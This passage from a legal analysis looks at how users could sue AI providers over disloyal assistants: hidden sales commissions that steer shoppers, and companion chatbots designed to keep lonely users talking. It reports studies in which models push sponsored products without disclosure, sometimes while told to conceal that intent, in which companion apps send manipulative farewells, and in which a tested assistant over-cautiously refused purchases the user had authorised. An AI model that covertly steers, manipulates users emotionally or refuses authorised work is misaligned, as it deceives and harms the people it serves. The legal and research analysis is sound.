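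OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", so the California courts will probably have to decide whether it is a product. The rulings reported so far in the suits against OpenAI mostly concern procedure. In February 2026, an order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put *Raine* and 11 other cases before one court. Some plaintiffs in those cases say ChatGPT damaged their own mental health, so the cases may show whether such harm can support a claim when no one has died. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a separate case brought for the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg had "substantial doubt" the state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case. Neither order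 decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

### State consumer protection acts

Every state has a general statute against deceptive business practices, and many also prohibit unfair ones. A private plaintiff usually has to prove that a practice was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important and that it caused a loss.

These acts give the buyers in the steering case their best existing claim. If the provider advertised its assistant as a way to find the best price, the hidden commissions would make that statement misleading. The claim is harder to make if the provider promised nothing and kept quiet about the commissions. The buyers would then have to argue that an assistant spending their money implies that it is shopping on their behalf, and the provider would cite *Hopcraft* against them.

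A consumer protection claim still differs from a loyalty claim because disclosure can defeat it. If the provider labels its choices "sponsored" but keeps steering buyers to sellers who charge $25 more, a deception claim would probably fail because the provider is no longer hiding anything. The provider would still breach the HAI brief's separate rule against steering. A ban on unfair practices might cover some of these cases if the label were too vague for buyers to protect themselves. The statute that helped Mr Johnson in *Hopcraft* worked in a similar way.

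Consumer statutes are a poor fit for the dependence case. A provider that advertised better mental health while its own data showed the reverse would be deceiving its users, but many of these statutes compensate only for lost money or property. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can recover money the company took from them but not damages for illness. The user might get her subscription fees back, but she might have no claim if the companion was free.

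Garcia's suit included a claim under Florida's consumer protection act and another for unjust enrichment, which seeks the return of a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. Like a loyalty claim, unjust enrichment focuses on what the company gained. But the benefit must normally have come from the plaintiff, and the case settled before a final ruling on how unjust enrichment applies to an AI companion.

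### The new chatbot statutes

Since 2025, several states have passed laws specifically about AI companions. California, Oregon and Washington let users sue under these laws, but the terms differ by state.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, its operator must say that it isn't. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

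A person who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" can obtain an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. To get the fixed sum, she doesn't have to prove how much she lost, but she must prove that the violation injured her. The law does not prohibit manipulation, so a companion chatbot could flatter an adult for hours a day without violating it, as long as nobody mistook the chatbot for a person and its suicide protocol worked.

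The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) takes effect in January 2027 and uses almost the same remedy. The user must show "an ascertainable loss of money or property or other injury in fact", and can then recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A court may award attorney's fees to a winning plaintiff but doesn't have to. The bill's definition of a companion is narrower than California's, because the system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A system that only responds to the user might not qualify.

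Oregon goes further than California on manipulation, but only where the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor. The operator must then take reasonable measures to stop the companion from giving rewards or affirmations to maximise time spent. It must also prevent messages that simulate distress or abandonment when the minor tries to leave. Of all the provisions in the three laws, the rule on rewards is the closest to a duty of loyalty, because it applies when the purpose is to keep the user engaged. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* says the attorney general cannot enforce the statute, so enforcement depends entirely on private suits.

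Washington's law also begins in January 2027. The House's version of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) contains a longer list of "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Its eight examples include:

- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- simulated loneliness or guilt when the user wants to stop
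- outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends
- requests for purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going.

These could almost describe the dependence case, but they apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the Act as signed, describes the same limit. Adults get the protections against self-harm and a notice, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that the chatbot is artificial.

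The bill makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's existing consumer protection act, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. It creates no separate action for damages. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), another law firm's guide, implies that Washington offers statutory damages, but the bill sets no fixed sum. The consumer protection act lets people recover actual damages, which a court may triple up to a limit of $25,000.

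The older act lets people sue only for injury to their "business or property", which Washington courts read as excluding personal injury. A teenager whose AI companion deliberately isolated her might recover what she spent on in-app purchases, but probably not compensation for depression. She would need a negligence or product liability claim for that, and the jury could treat the violation as evidence that the company was careless.

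| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What the user must have suffered | Injury in fact | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Injury to business or property |
| Money available | Greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Actual damages, which a court may triple up to a limit |
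| Protection from manipulation | None | Minors only | Minors only |
| Protection for adults | Notice if the chatbot seems human; suicide protocol | Notice if the chatbot seems human; suicide protocol | Regular notices; suicide protocol |

Other states do not give users their own right to sue. New York's companion law, in effect since November 2025, requires regular notices and a suicide protocol much like the others, but the attorney general enforces it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's private right of action drew attention because it could lead to large damages claims. Orrick also lists new laws in Nebraska and Idaho, both effective in July 2027, and a Tennessee ban on AI systems that present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. None of the duties Orrick describes is a duty of loyalty.

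The three laws that allow private suits do not use the words "loyalty" or "fiduciary", and they do not prohibit hidden commissions. A shopping assistant is also unlikely to count as a companion. California and Oregon exclude software used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that both shops and chats might still qualify, but its provider could comply by giving the notices and maintaining the suicide protocol while still taking commissions.

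The lonely user in the dependence case gets little help if she is an adult. She could sue in California or Oregon if the operator had no suicide protocol and the lack of one contributed to her illness, but not simply because the companion encouraged her to depend on it. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with California's law doesn't guarantee compliance with Washington's or Oregon's, partly because those two states have stricter rules on manipulation. Those rules would help her only if she were under 18.

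### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment may limit suits based on what a chatbot says, because it restricts the power of courts as well as legislatures to penalise speech. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. The court agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

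The parties in the Florida State University case are still arguing over OpenAI's First Amendment defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October 2026 a victim's widow asked the court to reject it. A ruling that the output is speech would not necessarily defeat a loyalty claim, since a lawyer who misleads a client for personal profit can't escape liability by calling the advice free speech. In the steering case, the buyers object mainly to a secret payment, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. The defence is stronger in the dependence case, because a court would have to distinguish unlawful encouragement from ordinary warmth. The user in that case would do better to challenge the training objective than the content of particular messages.

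Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content, so a social network usually isn't liable for a user's defamatory post. An AI company can argue that its model only rearranges material that other people wrote. Plaintiffs answer that the company's own system composed the reply, and that their complaint is about its design. Mondaq's article lists human-like behaviour, persistent memory and engagement-driven conversation among the design choices plaintiffs cite.

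Section 230 still appears to be available as a defence for AI companies, although Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have already rejected it for chatbots. Less than three weeks before Stan's article, the National Law Review described it as a defence that AI companies may raise, and the rulings it reports from *Garcia* concerned speech and product status. In the dependence case, the defence looks weak because the companion generates its own messages. A shopping provider has a somewhat better argument because the sellers wrote the product listings, but the buyers are complaining that the provider took a secret payment for choosing a listing, not about the listing's content.

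### What the terms of use disclaim

Even if a user has a valid claim, the provider may say she gave it up when she accepted the terms of use. Loyal Agents, a research project on assistants that serve their users, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. All four shift risk to the user, for example by offering the service "as is" or making her responsible for how she uses the output. None expressly denies that the provider is her agent or fiduciary, and paying for a subscription makes little difference. But the business terms from OpenAI and xAI call the parties independent contractors and deny any agency relationship.

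The consumer terms don't address loyalty, which helps users slightly because a provider can't point to a clause in which they agreed that it owed them none. But a provider could add such a clause in its next update. Whether the clause would work depends on where the duty comes from.

If the duty rests on what the provider undertook to do, a disclaimer is evidence that it did not undertake to be loyal. The disclaimer isn't conclusive, because courts generally look at how the parties actually deal with each other as well as the label they chose. If a provider advertises a devoted personal assistant but denies any devotion in its terms, a court could compare the two. Lange's argument that design can create an undertaking despite the contract would support the user's claim.

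Once a fiduciary relationship exists, a general consent clause won't protect the provider, because blanket consent to future disloyalty isn't valid. A statement that the company "may receive compensation from partners" gives a buyer too little information to judge what she is giving up.

A statute can forbid or allow waivers of fiduciary duties. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the model for the HAI proposal, generally voids any agreement that relieves a fiduciary of its responsibilities. Delaware lets the members of a limited liability company remove fiduciary duties by contract, but not the basic duty of good faith. If a loyalty statute for AI assistants didn't address waivers, providers could ask courts to enforce them.

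Loyal Agents also found terms that cap a provider's liability. Google's terms limit it to the greater of $200 or 12 months of fees, and xAI's to the greater of $100 or the fees paid. In the steering case, these caps would hardly affect ordinary compensation, because each buyer lost only $25. They could matter if a court raised the award to $500 per buyer to make up for the breaches that no one sues over.

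In the dependence case, a $200 cap would eliminate nearly all of the damages for a serious illness. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits when a company has caused personal injury deliberately or through gross carelessness, and California law voids contracts that excuse a party's own fraud or wilful injury. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI has relied in *Raine* on both limited liability and "misuse" of ChatGPT. That case may therefore test how far the terms of use protect a provider after a user's death.

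## Finding out that an assistant was disloyal

People don't sue over a breach they don't suspect. The 5% enforcement probability in the steering case was based on an assumed 20% chance that anyone would discover the steering, and 20% may be too high. Even a buyer who later finds the same item for $25 less will probably assume the assistant made a mistake.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how often shoppers notice that an assistant is promoting sponsored products. They had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book, either from a search page or by chatting with one of five language models. A random fifth of the books were secretly labelled as sponsored. When the researchers told the model to promote those books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of people using a search page that listed sponsored books first.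 Only 22.3% of the people the model tried to persuade reported any bias when a survey asked about it. When the researchers also told the model to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book and 14.6% reported bias.

If 22.3% of 10 million buyers were suspicious, that would be more than two million people, and some would surely complain. But their suspicions would not be evidence, and users have less to notice when an assistant buys without discussion. The tactics most closely associated with successful persuasion were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this kind of omission and selective emphasis is hard to detect under the law of loyalty.

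### Pattern, motive and design

A plaintiff may have to show a pattern in the assistant's outputs, a commercial motive for it, and a design choice that connects the two. In the steering case, the pattern is that the assistant keeps choosing more expensive sellers, the motive is the commission, and the design choice might be a line in the system prompt, the provider's hidden instructions to the assistant. In the dependence case, the pattern is that the companion discourages its user from leaving, the motive is revenue from longer use, and the design choice is training the companion to retain users.

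How much she must prove depends on the claim. If a court treats the provider as a fiduciary, she only needs to prove that there was a hidden commission. A rule against steering, like the one in the HAI brief, would also require her to prove that the payment affected the choices. In the dependence case, the motive is easy to show because the company's prices and advertising are public, but the design choice is much harder to prove.

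A pattern alone is weak evidence of disloyalty because the provider may have had nothing to do with it. The model may favour famous brands that it often encountered in training. Sellers may also write product pages to influence assistants. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) used an extreme form of this tactic, with invented clinical trials and fake endorsements from dermatologists. The shopping site may also be responsible. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of assistants that operate websites, the assistants made the best purchase only 75.0% of the time when the site ranked products in its own favour.

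### The user's own records

A user can usually save her conversations. In the dependence case, months of messages might show the companion pleading with her to stay or disparaging her friends, but they would not show why it did so.

Chat logs are less useful in the steering case because they don't list the offers that the assistant rejected. A single recommendation may also be due to chance. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. The recommended products often changed between repetitions. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, the answers named a best product in some repetitions but not in others.

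Disloyalty is easier to detect across many logs than in one. An assistant that chose impartially between two equivalent sellers would pick the one paying a commission about half the time. One such choice is weak evidence of disloyalty, but 80 out of 100 would be almost impossible by chance. A lawyer would need to collect logs from many buyers and reconstruct the prices available when each one bought.

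### Tests that vary only the sponsor

A tester who controls the assistant's instructions can rule out most innocent explanations by changing the sponsor and keeping everything else the same. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 23 language models acting as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

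Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked for a flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so checking the facts in the replies would not have exposed the bias.

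In court, this study would be good evidence that a mild instruction can cause steering. It would not show that any provider gives such an instruction, because the researchers wrote it themselves. A plaintiff also can't safely infer the instruction from the outputs. When Wu and colleagues told two GPT-5 models to serve only the customer, the models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A provider could therefore give a loyal instruction and still get a disloyal pattern. That would be a failure of care rather than of loyalty, unless the provider knew about the pattern and left it alone because it was profitable.

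A defence lawyer would also attack the measurements. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. The main finding held up, but the measured rates were unreliable. Researchers in this field often use one language model to grade another's replies. For the same 1,000 replies, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the grader. An early version of the study's software, which gave the grader too little room to answer, produced a rate of 4.7%. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between. An expert witness would have to keep every reply, have people check the grades, and test the assistant close to the date of the disputed purchases.

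The tester must also behave like an ordinary buyer. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation cut sponsored choices from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten downloadable models, so a careful tester could miss steering that affects ordinary buyers. The tester's apparent wealth matters too. In Wu and colleagues' study, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% to users who seemed poor.

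An outsider testing a real product can't turn sponsorship on and off, but she can compare sellers who pay commissions with similar sellers who don't, or compare the assistant's choices before and after a commission deal begins. Both comparisons are weaker than a randomised test because paying sellers may also deliver faster or have better reviews. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the interface companies offer to software developers, though convenient for testing, is a poor substitute for the consumer product. When they sent the same question through both channels moments apart, the two answers shared on average only 12.0% of their cited websites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

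Most tests examine the assistant's answers, but it could also steer users with its questions, for example by asking a shopper about screen quality and never about her budget. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this with simulated data. It also notes a gap in the evidence from Salvi and colleagues, who offered participants $1 in place of the book they had chosen. Participants the model had steered were about as likely to keep their book as everyone else. The experiment is strong evidence that steering changes what people choose, but it doesn't show that they lost anything.

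### How companions respond to a goodbye

The best evidence of a pattern in the dependence case comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were judged manipulative, with rates from 13.5% at Chai to 59.0% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. Some of the manipulative replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

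The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who talked for 15 minutes to a companion built for the study. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. The most effective tactic was the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which they stayed for 98 seconds. It was also one of the least likely to provoke a lawsuit, since people who read it in a separate survey were no more likely than people who read a neutral farewell to think that the company deserved to be sued.

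A plaintiff could use the audit to show that manipulative farewells were common on the app she used in 2025. She would need her own logs to show that she received them, because the audit used simulated users and short conversations. The motive is plausible, since the five apps earn more when people stay longer, and Flourish's results suggest that a companion can work without these tactics. Flourish is only one app, though, so the comparison is weak. She would still lack evidence that the company chose this design, because De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training, from developers' instructions or by accident, and whether the designers knew about them. Character.ai could also argue that its users create many of its characters.

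### Testing for loyalty directly

Another approach is to write down what loyalty requires and check whether an assistant complies. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, built such a test for the Loyal Agents project at Stanford. It has 47 scenarios, 40 with consumers and seven with businesses. In one, a user wants a television for under $800, and the assistant knows it will earn a 3% commission on certain sales. To pass, the assistant must either disclose the commission and not let it influence the choice, or exclude the products that pay a commission.

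Greenwood ran the test on GPT-4o mini after telling the model its duties in the system prompt. A second model judged that GPT-4o mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. Most failures involved too much caution, such as refusing a purchase the user had clearly authorised. Only three of the 47 scenarios presented a commission or similar payment, and the model passed all three.

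These results provide little evidence about whether any commercial assistant is loyal, and Greenwood does not certify that any is. A plaintiff could use them to answer a provider that claims loyalty is technically impossible, though three scenarios are a small sample. A provider might cite a high score as evidence of its own loyalty. The plaintiff should ask how many scenarios involved a conflict of interest, and whether the provider tested the assistant with the same hidden instructions that customers' assistants receive.

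### Evidence from inside the company

Outside tests can establish a pattern, but proof of the design choice usually has to come from the company. Sometimes an employee leaks it. Cheong and colleagues cite leaked guidelines in which Meta permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Without the guidelines, a transcript of such a conversation might have looked like a malfunction. Plaintiffs can't count on leaks, because employees who leak risk their careers, and whistleblower laws often protect someone who reports to a government agency better than someone who gives documents to a private lawyer.

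A law could instead require providers to keep records, as Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would. A useful record would include the offers the assistant considered, their prices, any commission on each, and the version of the system prompt in use. A list of completed purchases would add little to the user's receipts. Agency law already requires human agents to account to their principals for money they receive, so a court that considered the provider a fiduciary might order it to account for its commissions.

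Pre-trial disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, is the most powerful tool. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. In the steering case, the buyers would ask for the commission contracts, the dated versions of the system prompt, and the results of internal experiments. Companies often test a change by giving two versions of a product to different groups of users. If the provider found in such a test that favouring paying sellers raised both users' prices and its own revenue, and then adopted that version, a single report on the test could prove the pattern, the motive and the design choice.

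The system prompt may not reveal the preference if the provider trained it into the model. The buyers would then need the training objectives (what the training rewarded). The lonely user in the dependence case would ask for the same material, along with any research on heavy users. Federal rules also let a party test an opponent's systems, so an expert could ask to run identical purchases with and without the sponsor's instruction. That test would be as rigorous as Wu and colleagues' experiment, but would use the provider's real product.

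A judge can limit disclosure by refusing requests that cost too much for what is at stake and by restricting who sees trade secrets. Cheong and colleagues point out that one company may train the model, another may run it, and a third may build the assistant. The plaintiff may then have to seek documents from all three. A company generally has to preserve evidence only once it can foresee a lawsuit, and by then it may have deleted old system prompts.

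### Pleading a case before seeing the documents

American plaintiffs generally get disclosure only if their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Federal courts require facts that make the claim plausible, and more detail for a fraud claim. Some state courts are more lenient. A government agency can often demand documents before it sues, but a private plaintiff usually can't. European courts have traditionally ordered less disclosure, although new EU product liability rules expand it.

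A pattern of behavior may not be enough for a lawsuit to proceed. In the leading American case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that telephone companies had conspired not to compete, and pointed out that the companies stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court found the complaint inadequate because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. A provider would make the same argument about an assistant that keeps choosing expensive sellers. The buyers would need the system prompt to refute that argument, but a court won't order the provider to hand over the prompt until their complaint is found adequate.

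Courts sometimes make allowances for plaintiffs' limited access to evidence. In *Braden v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), an employee alleged that his company's retirement plan offered needlessly expensive funds and that the funds made undisclosed payments to the plan's trustee. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, reasoning that people in his position rarely have inside information before disclosure, so a judge may draw reasonable inferences from the facts they do have. The steering case also involves an overpriced choice and a secret payment from the company that benefited.

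*Braden* suggests what a buyer's complaint should contain. The strongest would combine a controlled comparison of paying and non-paying sellers, examples of cheaper equivalent offers, and some public sign of a commission, such as a seller's affiliate programme. Even a well-funded plaintiff might fail if the commission left no public trace. The companion user could plead her own logs, an audit like De Freitas and colleagues', and the company's reliance on engagement, which might make it plausible that the product was designed to retain users. However, test results cannot establish that the provider is a fiduciary, and the judge may decide that question on the same motion.

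### When the provider must prove fairness

Plaintiffs normally have to prove every part of their case. In fiduciary law, however, once a plaintiff proves that the fiduciary had a conflict of interest in a transaction, the fiduciary often has to prove that the deal was fair or that the other person agreed to it after full disclosure. This puts the burden on the party with the records. Delaware courts, for example, can require a controlling shareholder who does business with the company to prove that both the process and the price were fair. For some fiduciaries, even a fair deal is a breach if the other person did not consent.

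The Employee Retirement Income Security Act applies a similar idea from the start of a case. It bans certain dealings between a retirement plan and the companies that serve it, but exempts some, such as necessary services at a reasonable price. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that employees don't have to allege that no exemption applies. The plan's managers have to raise and prove an exemption. If a loyalty statute treated undisclosed commissions the same way, a buyer would have to allege the commission but not the provider's reasons for each recommendation.

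Shifting the burden of proof would help most in the steering case. Once the buyers proved the commission, the provider would have to show that its paying sellers deserved to be chosen. It would need records of the offers the assistant passed over. A provider that had kept no records would probably lose, which would give others a reason to keep them. The shift would help less in the dependence case, because a court has no market price for judging whether months of conversation were fair. It also would not normally establish that the companion caused the user's depression.

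The shift also doesn't help anyone who never discovers the conflict. Suppose it raised the steered buyers' chance of winning from 50% to 80%. With a 20% chance of discovery and a 50% chance that discovery leads to a suit, p would rise only from 5% to 8%, and the provider's expected liability from $12.5 million to $20 million. If mandatory records also made discovery certain, p would reach 40% and the expected liability $100 million, still less than the provider's $150 million gain.

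## Proving that the assistant caused the harm

A user who proves that her assistant was disloyal must also show that the disloyalty caused her loss to get compensation, though some remedies require no proof of loss.

In the steering case, proving causation is mostly arithmetic. If the provider's records show an equivalent offer that the assistant would have chosen without the commission, the loss is the difference in price. The provider can argue that some buyers would have chosen the more expensive seller anyway, perhaps for faster delivery. That argument might reduce the total damages, but it would not defeat the claim. The dependence case is much harder, because nobody can know how the user's year would have gone without the companion's disloyal design.

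### What counts as a cause

A breach is a but-for cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. For the lonely user, the right comparison is the same companion trained on something other than retention, not life without a companion. If a loyal companion would have left her just as isolated, the provider's disloyalty did not cause her depression, even if the companion did. A study that compares users with non-users therefore doesn't quite test but-for causation.

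When either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm, the but-for test oddly counts neither. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The same could happen if the user's marriage ended that year and either the divorce or the companion alone would have made her ill. In such cases, courts ask whether the breach was a substantial factor in the harm.

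California uses the substantial-factor test for negligence generally. Its standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases the judge can add the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A plaintiff can therefore win even if other things in her life contributed to the harm, but she usually still has to pass the but-for test.

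Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct wrongful. Depression that follows isolation falls within that limit, because isolation is the obvious danger of training an AI companion to keep lonely people talking. If a long chat made a user leave home late and a car hit her, a court would probably not hold the provider liable, even though the chat was a but-for cause of the accident.

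If the user killed herself, the provider might argue that her decision broke the causal chain. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that ended the responsibility of anyone who had wronged the person earlier. They made exceptions where the wrong produced an impulse the person could not control, or where the defendant had a duty to prevent suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. Many courts now also consider whether the suicide was foreseeable. In California, a companion provider would struggle to argue that it was not, because the law requires a suicide protocol. But the plaintiff would still have to prove that the design contributed to the death, and the provider could blame the user's earlier illness or her misuse of the product.

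### Whether such a design can cause depression

A plaintiff who blames an assistant's design for their depression has to prove both general causation, that the design can cause depression, and specific causation, that it caused theirs. Plaintiffs usually do this with expert witnesses, and a judge may exclude an expert whose reasoning is unsound.

The closest ruling on general causation concerns social media. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl considered eleven experts the plaintiffs had hired to testify about harm to minors. She looked to *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024) for guidance. In that California appeal, a railway worker had died of lymphoma after working around diesel exhaust, and no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. One expert had estimated that the same exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million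 people, an increase in risk of less than half a percentage point. The appeals court ruled that the expert could testify that the exhaust was more likely than not a cause. It reasoned that epidemiological studies show only associations, and that an expert has to judge from all the evidence whether an association is causal. It added that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose the chance to have their case heard because the research is unfinished.

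That reasoning helps people harmed by AI companions, which are also new. But Kuhl also discussed *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), which the plaintiffs lost. Their expert blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on a single trial. The trial's investigators had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and the expert had not considered other human studies that found no association. He had also misapplied the Bradford Hill analysis, a list of nine considerations that includes how strong an association is and whether studies agree. The courts excluded his opinion.

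*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that Kuhl let ten of the experts testify although many of the studies they relied on showed only correlations. Correlations are especially hard to interpret for AI companions, because loneliness may explain both the use and the depression.

Randomly assigning people to a retention-trained companion or a loyal one would avoid that problem. The provider may have run a similar experiment when it tested the design on some of its users. But companies often stop such tests after a few weeks, too early to detect an illness that takes a year to develop. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative farewells prolong a chat, but it did not measure depression.

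### Whether it caused this person's depression

Even perfect evidence of general causation may not prove that an assistant's design harmed any one user. Suppose that an AI companion has 10 million users, and that its disloyal design raises the share who become depressed in a year from 2% to 3%. The design then causes 100,000 extra cases that year, raising the total from 200,000 to 300,000.

Nobody can tell from these figures which sufferers are the extra ones. The relative risk, RR, is the risk with the design divided by the risk without it, here 3% ÷ 2% = 1.5. The chance that a given sufferer is an extra case is

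(RR − 1)/RR = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

A civil plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Statistics alone can show that only if the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. In this example, the provider caused 100,000 of the 300,000 illnesses, yet every sufferer would lose if she had no other evidence.

Some courts have made this arithmetic a rule. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law required parents who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach to the same drug in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). Other courts let a plaintiff combine a smaller relative risk with evidence about her own case.

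Evidence about the individual can change the answer a great deal, because the average hides large differences between users. The risks below are invented.

| User | Risk without the design | Risk with the design | Chance that the design caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 2% | 3% | 33% |
| No earlier depression, strong social ties | 0.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| Earlier depression, average sensitivity to the design | 10% | 11% | 9% |
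| Earlier depression, high sensitivity to the design | 10% | 25% | 60% |

Earlier illness weakens a user's claim if it means she would probably have relapsed anyway, but not if it made her unusually vulnerable to the companion. Under tort law's "eggshell skull" rule, a wrongdoer must pay for all the harm it causes, even if a sturdier person would have suffered less. If the companion only worsened an existing depression, the provider owes compensation for the worsening.

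An expert on specific causation usually lists the possible causes of an illness and uses the patient's history to rule them out. For a user with depression, the expert would look for bereavement, unemployment, divorce and physical illness, and would check whether her mood worsened after her use of the companion increased and improved when she stopped. This method works less well for depression than for an illness with few causes. Depression often appears without an obvious trigger, so ruling out the known alternatives does not leave the companion as the only explanation.

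Both sides could also attack the assumptions behind the one-third figure. If lonely people were drawn to the retention-trained version, the provider did not cause some of the extra cases, and one third is too high. The figure is too low if the design also made other users depressed years earlier than they would have been, because those users were harmed as well.

### Paying for a share of the harm

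Under proportional liability, each sufferer would recover a share of her loss equal to the probability that the provider caused it. If each illness cost $30,000, all 300,000 sufferers would receive $10,000 each. The provider would pay $3 billion, which equals the cost of the 100,000 illnesses it caused. Under the ordinary rule, the provider can pay too little or too much. If the only evidence is statistical, it pays nothing when RR is 1.5. If RR were 2.1, it would have to compensate all 420,000 sufferers in full, although 200,000 of them would have become ill anyway.

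Proportional liability therefore gives the provider the incentive that Shavell's theory requires, if a court can estimate RR and every sufferer files a claim. But it compensates individuals badly, because the 100,000 people whom the design made ill get only a third of what they lost, and the other 200,000 are paid for an illness the provider did not cause.

American courts have not adopted a general rule that defendants pay in proportion to the risk they created. The nearest doctrine is loss of chance, which lets a patient whose doctor negligently missed a cancer recover damages for a reduced chance of survival, even if she would probably have died anyway. Many states accept the doctrine but largely confine it to medical malpractice, and a California appeals court rejected it in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). In Britain, the House of Lords made employers pay in proportion to the risk they had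 created in *Barker v Corus* (2006), a case about a cancer caused by asbestos. Parliament restored full liability for that cancer within months. A user who sues over dependence on an assistant would probably need a statute to recover damages on this basis.

Market-share liability solves a different problem, in which plaintiffs know what product harmed them but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but they could not tell which of many manufacturers had supplied it. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Some states followed California, but others, including Illinois and Iowa, refused.

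Market-share liability gives the lonely user little help, because she knows which company's companion she used and is unsure only whether it made her ill. It probably wouldn't help someone who used several companions either, because courts generally require the products to be interchangeable, as DES pills made to one formula were, and companions differ in training and design.

### The trial of Meta and YouTube

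The nearest test of the dependence case is *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, which a Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026. K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the verdict, blamed Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube for damaging her mental health when she was a child. Hers was a representative case from a pool of more than 1,600 plaintiffs, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

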